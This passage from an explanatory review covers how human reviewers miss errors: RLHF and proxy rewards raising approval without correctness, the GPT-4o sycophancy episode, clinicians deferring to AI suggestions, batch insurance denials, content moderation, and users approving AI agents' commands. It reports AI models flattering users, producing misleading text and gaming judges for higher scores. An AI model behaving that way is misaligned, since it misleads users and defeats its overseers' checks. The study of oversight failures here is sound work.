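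Separate evidence indicates that training can raise both ratings and misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment in which RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, evasive wording and literally true but misleading statements.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

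A similar problem affected ChatGPT, which had a very large audience, in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes the clicks probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

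Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call". Users' approval had already helped to train the model, so their approval in a trial could hardly show that training had overvalued it, and the testers' vague unease was more independent evidence.

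OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, or report whether the update made factual answers less accurate. The episode shows a company mistaking approval for the behaviour it wanted, which included honest disagreement, but it is weaker evidence about factual accuracy than an experiment with gold labels.

### Evidence from 2026

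Newer experiments show that optimisation can still raise a score without raising correctness, although most of them use automatic scores instead of human reviewers. The clearest example is in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which follows a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward. Across 320 test examples, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early in training. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the reward rose.

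The same thing can happen without any training. Wahi describes a working system in which an automatic process revised the model's instructions so that more of its explanations would pass an AI judge. One revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by adopting vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

Human preferences can also track correctness reasonably well. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people who could see the relevant context compared pairs of final answers. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good, and in the other 57 their preference agreed with a correctness score 41 times (72%). The sample is small and an AI judge produced the correctness score, but training on preferences like these would reward correctness to some extent.

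None of these studies repeats Wen and colleagues' design on a current model, with human reviewers and gold labels before and after training. They make it likely that the mechanism still operates, but they do not measure how much harder today's training makes errors to catch.

### Rewards that need no human rater

One response to this problem is to replace human raters with automatic checks, such as running tests on a program or verifying a formal proof. This is possible for a growing range of tasks, and neither fatigue nor a confident tone affects these checks.

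The strongest support for this reply comes from Wen and colleagues themselves. They also trained models on true correctness, rewarding them for choosing the right option on questions and for writing programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False approvals increased far less than under the original rewards, even though the reviewers were just as hurried.

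But the reward that made reviewers worse at judging programs was also automatic. It ran only two easy tests, while the better reward ran the full set. The result depended on how much of the target the tests covered, so replacing raters with software helps only if the software checks more than the raters did. Passing the tests is an easy attribute whenever the tests leave out something that matters. Even a full set usually checks only part of what a program should do, and Wahi notes that it may ignore how much memory or time the program uses.

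A proof checker is much harder to satisfy by accident or with clever wording, because it verifies every step. But it does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone leaves out a condition or defines a term too loosely, the proof may be valid but prove something else. A person still has to read the statement, though a passing result makes it tempting to skip this step.

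Medical advice is harder still. The clinic could reward answers about methotrexate that contain the words "once a week", but an answer with ten times the right weekly dose would pass, and a correct answer about a cancer regimen might fail. A better test would compare the drug, disease, dose and interval with a reference, but it would work only for questions its designers had foreseen. People would still have to judge many things patients need from an answer, such as a warning suited to their other illnesses.

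Rewarding only the final result also leaves the explanation untrained. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing the right option on the reading questions, the answers became more accurate, but the models' arguments were often unconvincing and led reviewers to say they were unsure. Someone who has to approve an answer gets little help from such an explanation, unless developers also train the model to make its answers easy to check.

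## How clinicians check AI suggestions and drafts

In experiments, clinicians approve many AI errors despite having advantages that most hired raters lack. They know the subject, can usually consult the patient's records, and are responsible for what happens next. Missing expertise is therefore probably not the main reason reviewers approve errors. What goes wrong depends on whether clinicians are reading a scan, signing off a letter or approving insurance decisions in bulk.

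### Scans that come with a suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

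| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. On the 12 images with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists on average graded between two and three correctly, and very experienced radiologists between five and six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

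Nobody read the images without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong unaided. Ten correct suggestions in a row had also given them good reason to trust the system. The scores don't show whether a radiologist studied the image and then deferred to the suggestion, or just copied it.

In the eye-tracking study *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening service read 60 cases unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

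The readers kept looking in those cases, fixating on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked unaided. That 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, so they probably looked at much the same tissue but took the absence of a mark as a sign of health. This seems more like deference to the machine than a failure to check.

Readers did not defer to the AI's false alarms in the same way. In 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% unaided. One example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may explain why. Six of the ten readers flagged a healthy breast when working alone, but only two did when the AI showed three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 10 to 35 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured readers, in which case they were still deferring to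 the AI, and its scores happened to lead them to the correct answer.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) provides clearer evidence of deference. Radiology residents chose both a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the resident still categorised the image correctly, the resident changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Residents who got the category right had answered the question about the image, so neither substitution nor carelessness explains why they gave up the right plan.

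Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI raised false alarms on brain scans, the share of those scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. But each group contributed only 30 readings with the AI, and the very experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study were still clearly susceptible to automation bias.

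These experiments contain many more AI errors than a useful screening system would make, so they provide little evidence about whether AI helps overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. An eye-tracking study described by RSNA (2025) also found that AI improved detection and helped radiologists concentrate on suspicious areas.

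The results are compatible. Suppose an AI system misses one cancer in ten, and readers become 32 percentage points less likely to catch the cancers it misses, as in Taib and colleagues' study. They will still find more cancers in total if the system raises their sensitivity on the other nine by more than about 3.6 points. A hospital could therefore be right to adopt the system even though its radiologists have become worse at catching the system's mistakes, but it should not count those radiologists as an independent check.

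### Diagnostic advice in words

A language model can include reasons with its advice, which should give doctors more to check. In 2025 a randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training helps doctors check that advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* enrolled 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

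The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. If they did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice, so in most of those cases they probably resisted the advice or never relied on it.

Every doctor had access to AI advice, so part of the gap may reflect help to the second group rather than harm to the first. Agreement with a wrong suggestion also does not prove that the suggestion caused the doctor's error. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro addressed this problem in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) by running the AI in the background even when doctors could not see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice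 consultations with simulated patients chosen to be difficult to diagnose.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. More than two-thirds of what looked like deference to the AI was therefore error that doctors also made without it, and the remaining 17 points could be due to chance (*p* = .09). Overall, doctors with the AI included the right diagnosis among their top three more often, 74.6% against 62.3%. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the system, but the people who judged the diagnoses did not know which doctors had used it.

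The form of the advice also seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with no time limit. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or at the top of a list of five possibilities with a short justification for each.

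When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 25–31% of the time if they saw little explanation and 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the list adopted its first item 63–80% of the time. Whether the accompanying explanation was correct made little difference.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but radiologists who saw the reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw only the model's answer. The reasoning group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate overall than radiologists working alone. It was also more accurate than the answer-only group, but that advantage must have come from something other than rejecting wrong diagnoses, such as the model's own accuracy, which was 80% with reasoning and 75% without.

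The figures for the list need caution too. The model's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and in four or five with the other formats, and these were not all the same cases, so the list's errors may have been more believable. Spitzer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that five named options look like a complete set and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. If so, the radiologists replaced the question they were asked, what the patient had, with the question of which listed option fitted best.

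In this study, the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. A radiologist who copied all its answers would have been more accurate than the average colleague, but would have caught none of the model's mistakes.

### Signing off a draft

A doctor who approves an AI-written letter has to judge every statement in it, and usually has other letters waiting. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. The doctors reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

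According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

A summary by epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each faulty draft properly, and that seven to nine (35–45%) sent it unchanged. So four to eight doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in place. These doctors had evidently read at least part of the draft, so careless clicking does not explain their mistakes. They may have been judging whether the reply was clear and kind, which would be substitution, or they may have considered the faulty statement and believed it.

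The doctors who changed nothing are even harder to classify, because a doctor who reads every word and finds no fault leaves the same record as one who reads nothing. Biro and colleagues also did not set out to test whether errors were harder to spot in better-written drafts.

In everyday use, doctors seem less ready to accept AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study also edited drafts but left the errors in.

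Checking properly may also cancel out the time saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there compared AI-written replies with real ones and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. They concluded that editing a draft may take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch. If so, a clinic that saves a lot of time with such drafts has reason to ask how thoroughly its doctors are checking them.

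The same issue arises with visit notes, which many clinics now draft with AI scribes that listen to the consultation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* includes editing data for 960 such notes. Doctors left 14.9% of them untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which partly reflects their specialties but probably also their habits. These rates don't measure how many errors doctors caught, because a good draft needs few changes and a doctor can rewrite half a note for style while leaving the wrong dose in.

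### Errors that review removes

Some edits do correct content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revised apparent factual errors in names, doses and test details, and also reorganised and shortened the text. They were clearly comparing the draft with what they knew about the patient. However, because the study looked at edits, it could not count the errors that clinicians left unchanged.

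The best result for human review comes from a study cited in *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes. In that study, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Speech recognition errors may be unusually easy to catch, because many of them look odd on the page. O'Kane and colleagues mention a system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that. In another trial, a junior doctor found "axial dressing" where the speaker had said "Aquacel dressing", which a nurse would probably notice too. Language models write the later summary more fluently, so their errors are less likely to stand out.

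An evaluation of AI-written letters for cancer patients had similar results. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, asked seven oncologists to mark every error in 50 letters that explained treatment recommendations in plain German. For half the letters, the model had examples of an expert's writing to imitate. Those letters scored better on most automatic measures of quality, but the oncologists found an error that could harm the patient in 10 of 25, compared with 5 of 25 without the examples. The most common type of error also changed from language errors to factual errors.

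With so few letters, the difference could be due to chance. But the oncologists found dangerous errors when their task was to mark each one and classify its type and severity. Doctors rarely do this when they sign off letters in a clinic. Pakull and colleagues did not test how many of the same errors the oncologists would catch if they only had to approve or edit the letter.

Most of the evidence on ordinary practice comes from clinicians' own reports. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a large Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for documents at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and 64% of the users had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the AI more tended to check less (a correlation of −.31).

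Few people admit to skipping a check that their job requires, so 70% is probably too high. Unnoticed substitution would inflate it further. But about 73% of the users said they were concerned about factual errors, close to the 77% among their colleagues. They knew about the risk and still left nearly a third of the outputs without a full check, which looks more like a decision made under a heavy workload than unnoticed substitution.

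### What the draft leaves out

Even a reviewer who checks every line can miss what the draft omits. Suppose a patient on methotrexate mentions in passing that she has mouth ulcers, which can be an early sign of poisoning by the drug. If the AI scribe records the wrong dose, the doctor can compare it with the prescription. But every sentence in the note may be true even if the scribe leaves out the ulcers. The doctor would then have to remember the remark without a prompt, or notice that the note doesn't mention side effects and wonder why.

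False statements are easier to catch than omissions, partly because people generally find it easier to recognise something than to recall it. Checking for false statements also takes less work. A note with 30 statements needs at most 30 checks, but a search for omissions has to cover everything the patient said and everything the doctor should have asked. The reliable way to do that is to go back to the recording, and replaying a 15-minute visit takes 15 minutes. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

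Omissions are also common. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI scribes invented 1.47% of the sentences in their notes, and that 3.45% of the sentences in the conversations belonged in the record but were left out. Of the inventions, 44% were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. That is about 6.5 serious inventions per 1,000 sentences of notes and 5.8 serious omissions per 1,000 sentences of conversation. A conversation usually has many more sentences than its note, so serious omissions probably outnumber serious inventions.

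A high rating for quality does not rule them out. Stoiacovici and colleagues describe an earlier blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries, in which reviewers judged those written by AI to be as good overall as those written by doctors. Yet the AI summaries contained more errors, mostly omissions, and reviewers rated them as potentially more harmful. (AI does not always omit more than people do. O´Kane and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which it omitted less than clinicians but invented more.)

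A well-organised draft may also make readers less likely to look for gaps. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on fault trees, diagrams that set out the possible causes of a failure. The research suggests that the more causes a diagram lists, the more complete it seems and the less likely people are to think of a missing one. A note with a heading for every topic could have the same effect. A doctor asked whether the note is complete might then substitute the easier question of whether it looks complete. This seems likely to explain why reviewers miss omissions, but none of these studies tested it.

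The unmarked cancers in Taib and colleagues' study were omissions too. Readers became better at dismissing false marks but much worse at finding cancers with no mark. The same could happen with text if doctors learn to correct what a draft contains and stop thinking about what it should contain. The "line by line" checking that Stoiacovici and colleagues asked about would not prevent this, because it covers only what is already in the draft.

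### Denials in batches

Reviewers can check less when they know less about a case. For *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten junior doctors in Ireland who had tried an AI scribe on simulated ward rounds. One suggested having a single intern check and print the notes so that the others could do urgent jobs instead of writing up 15 patients. This would save time, but an intern who had missed part of the round would have no memory of it to compare with the notes.

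Health insurance provides a far more extreme case of bulk approval. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, March 2023) describes PxDx, a system used by the large American insurer Cigna. PxDx flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the diagnosis listed. The company's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

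At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone judge whether a test was medically necessary, so the doctors were not judging anything about the individual claims. The substitution was in the rule, which checked whether two codes matched instead of whether the patient needed the test. The doctor's signature then made the result look like a medical opinion.

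Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx used simple code matching, not AI, and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The point about care is fair, but patients could still be left with the bill. If matching codes requires no medical judgment, it is unclear why doctors' signatures were needed.

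The investigation did not establish how many of the denials were wrong. Appeals would not show this either, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including the argument that Cigna had misinterpreted its own insurance plans, which said a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. The judge did not rule on whether Cigna had broken the law.

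Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting an algorithm decide to deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. This rule might not have stopped PxDx, since a doctor signed every denial. An Arizona law passed in 2025 goes further and requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgment. Because a director can sign a denial in about a second, regulators enforcing the law will need evidence of what the director looked at, such as which records they opened and for how long.

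## Fast yes-or-no review: content moderation and agent approvals

A content moderator who had to judge 600 posts in an eight-hour shift would have only 48 seconds for each, though that is more than Cigna's doctors spent on a denial. People who approve the actions of AI agents can take as long as they like, but a click takes a second and the agent waits until they make it. Both groups answer yes or no many times a day, mostly about harmless items.

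### How a post reaches a moderator

A post usually reaches a moderator because a user reported it or a classifier, a model that scores posts for likely violations, flagged it. *QUEST* (2021), a paper on simulating review queues, describes platforms sending moderators borderline posts and a sample of the posts the classifier flagged, to check whether the classifier was right. Whether a post goes to a moderator can depend on the type of content, how many people have seen it and the classifier's confidence.

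*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of sorting on 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, which trained native speakers had labelled. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The classifiers were bad at deciding which tweets were hateful but good at ranking them, and about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. On those averages, a moderator reviewing the top 3.2% would find that roughly one tweet in 22 was hateful.

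Many of the other tweets look like hate. Among the top 0.5% of scores, 38% of tweets were merely offensive, with profane or aggressive language that did not target a protected group. The classifiers also failed to distinguish quoting hate from expressing it. A slur is fairly good evidence of an attack in a random sample of tweets, but much weaker evidence in a queue that a classifier has already filled with offensive language. Moderators who go by the words therefore learn little that the classifier's sorting hasn't already captured.

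Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The audit doesn't show how many of them a moderator had seen. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that the reported number of moderators could have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, even with a well-ordered queue. So many of the tweets left online were probably never reviewed, and better judgment by moderators would not have changed that.

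### Judging the words instead of the attack

A moderator who judges posts by their offensive words will often be wrong about posts in African American English (AAE), a dialect in which some words that outsiders find insulting can be neutral or friendly. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the AAE example "I saw his ass yesterday", which means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the other version 6%.

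In two widely used sets of labelled tweets, the crowdworkers' labels "offensive" and "abusive" correlated with AAE (.42 and .35). The AAE tweets in those sets may really have been more offensive, especially as the researchers behind one set had searched for tweets using a list of hateful terms. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 of the tweets. Separate groups of workers saw each tweet alone, with its likely dialect, or with a prompt to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

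| What workers saw | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same for every group, so workers who went only by vocabulary would have answered the same way in each group. The drop suggests that some workers had been reacting to the words and could take the speaker into account when something reminded them to. It might also mean that workers didn't want to seem prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise. There were no gold labels, so we can't tell how many of the changed answers became correct. The wording of the question is also a problem because almost any slur could offend someone, so "yes" may have been a reasonable literal answer.

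Classifiers trained on such labels learn the same bias. One wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier usually matched those labels. A company that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on AAE tweets, despite the higher rate of false positives. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. If platforms use classifiers like these to fill moderators' queues, annotators' reactions to vocabulary also affect which posts moderators see.

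Reminding annotators about dialect probably won't help with all of them. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared annotators' toxicity ratings with their beliefs. According to a later review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Reacting to rude words doesn't explain the result for anti-Black language. Some of these annotators may have considered whether a post attacked anyone and decided, by their own values, that it did not.

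### Accuracy targets and auditors

Employers usually score moderators by having someone else review a sample of their decisions. Casey Newton described one such system in *The Trauma Floor*, a 2019 article in The Verge about a Facebook contractor's office in Phoenix. Quality reviewers checked 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions a week, and Facebook employees checked some of the reviewers' verdicts. Moderators whose scores fell below 95% risked their jobs, and they lost marks for removing the right post for the wrong reason. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," one moderator told Newton. If the moderator and the reviewer both allowed an obvious cocaine sale, the decision counted as correct.

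Three disagreements in a sample of 50 lower the score to 94%, so even a moderator who agreed with the auditors 97% of the time in the long run would miss the target about one week in five by chance. It makes sense for a moderator in that position to ask "what will my auditor say?" instead of "does this break the rule?"

The two questions have the same answer when the auditor applies the rule correctly. In Coyne's terms, a moderator's job is arguably to extend the platform's judgment to new cases, so predicting that judgment is part of the work. But auditors also have a queue to get through. If they judge by the words alone, a moderator who recognises that a post is quoting a slur has to choose between the correct decision and the one the auditor will accept. Moderators who choose the second probably know they are answering a different question, unlike the people in Kahneman's experiments.

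An accuracy target is also easy to meet when violations are rare. In the top 3.2% of tweets described above, a moderator who left everything up would be right about hate speech roughly 95% of the time. (Real queues include spam, nudity and users' complaints, so the share of violations is likely to be higher.)

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must also break these down by language and pay for an independent audit every year. The Act does not require an error rate for human moderators, so a platform can comply without revealing how often they are wrong.

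*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) argues that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. Recall is hard to measure because someone has to search unflagged posts for violations. Counting the decisions a platform reverses on appeal is easier, but it misses harmful posts that stayed up and users who never appealed.

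### Approving an agent's next step

People who aren't moderators do similar work when they use AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

An agent's approval request often doesn't contain enough information to show whether the action is safe. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products show only "Allow this action?", while others show the raw command, which technical users can judge but most other people can't. Even programmers may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approval covers whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files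 and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but says that most requests are probably safe and routine. The approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users review badly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous. A user who rejects those 5 and 25 harmless ones has the same 97% approval rate as a user who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all 5 dangerous ones, though their catch rates are 100% and zero.

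The company also ran a test that does measure a catch rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

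Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests overall, and someone who rejected that share at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones. By that standard, at least some testers seem to have been reading the requests early in a session, but after 50 requests they did little better than chance. The comparison is rough because testers and ordinary users are different people. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others.

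There are other reasons for caution. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, an 86% false approval rate on commands that were meant to be obvious is hard to dismiss.

The test can't show whether testers judged the request by something other than its safety or just clicked without judging it. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that both happen. Software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, which may mean they were judging familiarity instead of safety. They also described sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry.

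Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for commands. A plan is in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure attention. People who approve every command may be supervising in some other way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action as agents' tasks get longer, and recommends asking for approval at set points chosen by risk and reversibility.

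### Plans and tests in place of code

Developers who use agents also have to decide whether the finished code is right. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, how they do this. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others relied on test results because these are easier to read than the code. Many skimmed. One developer said "I reviewed every line and they looked legit" about the code for a feature he had released in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

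This developer read everything, but he didn't know Go well, so he could judge only whether the code looked right. More time would not have helped him much.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these habits are necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, and "not lazy shortcuts". Several developers knew that relying on tests works only if the tests are good, and one thought people should take full responsibility for the tests and ignore the code. That is a reasonable division of labour, but people still have to judge whether the tests cover everything that matters, which is hard. Checking an agent's plan lacks the safeguard that tests provide, because the agent can write a good plan and then do something else.

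Dissanayake and colleagues also began with interviews. One of their 12 participants described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Another said they did not look at much of the agent's work "unless it is not working". The researchers had asked participants to recall times they accepted output without evaluating it carefully, so the interviews can't show how common this is.

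They then gave 36 people short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The code passed the required checks, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. In one task, a program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

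Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They made at least one check beyond the compulsory ones in 65 of the 71 cases, but tested a risk specific to the task in only 40 and produced evidence of the defect in 35. In 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. These participants seem to have settled for having done some checking, which is easier to establish than whether the code met its requirements. In five other cases, participants did examine whether the code worked, but failed to recognise the defect when their output exposed it.

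Confidence ratings would not have helped much in finding the defects participants missed. When participants missed a defect and gave a rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Skill made more difference. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small.

### Approvals over months

Code review on public projects gives some idea of how reviewers' behavior changes over longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) written by AI agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the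 first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably becoming habituated and inspecting less. They found that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, and that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. But they did not measure whether the code was right. All the agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved and deserved more approvals. Yu and colleagues treat the fall in comments as a sign of less effort, but better code would also need fewer comments.

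The median delay between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this mostly measures how long the change waited, so it is weak evidence about the review itself. Reviewers approved only 42.4% of changes even in the last tenth of their reviews.

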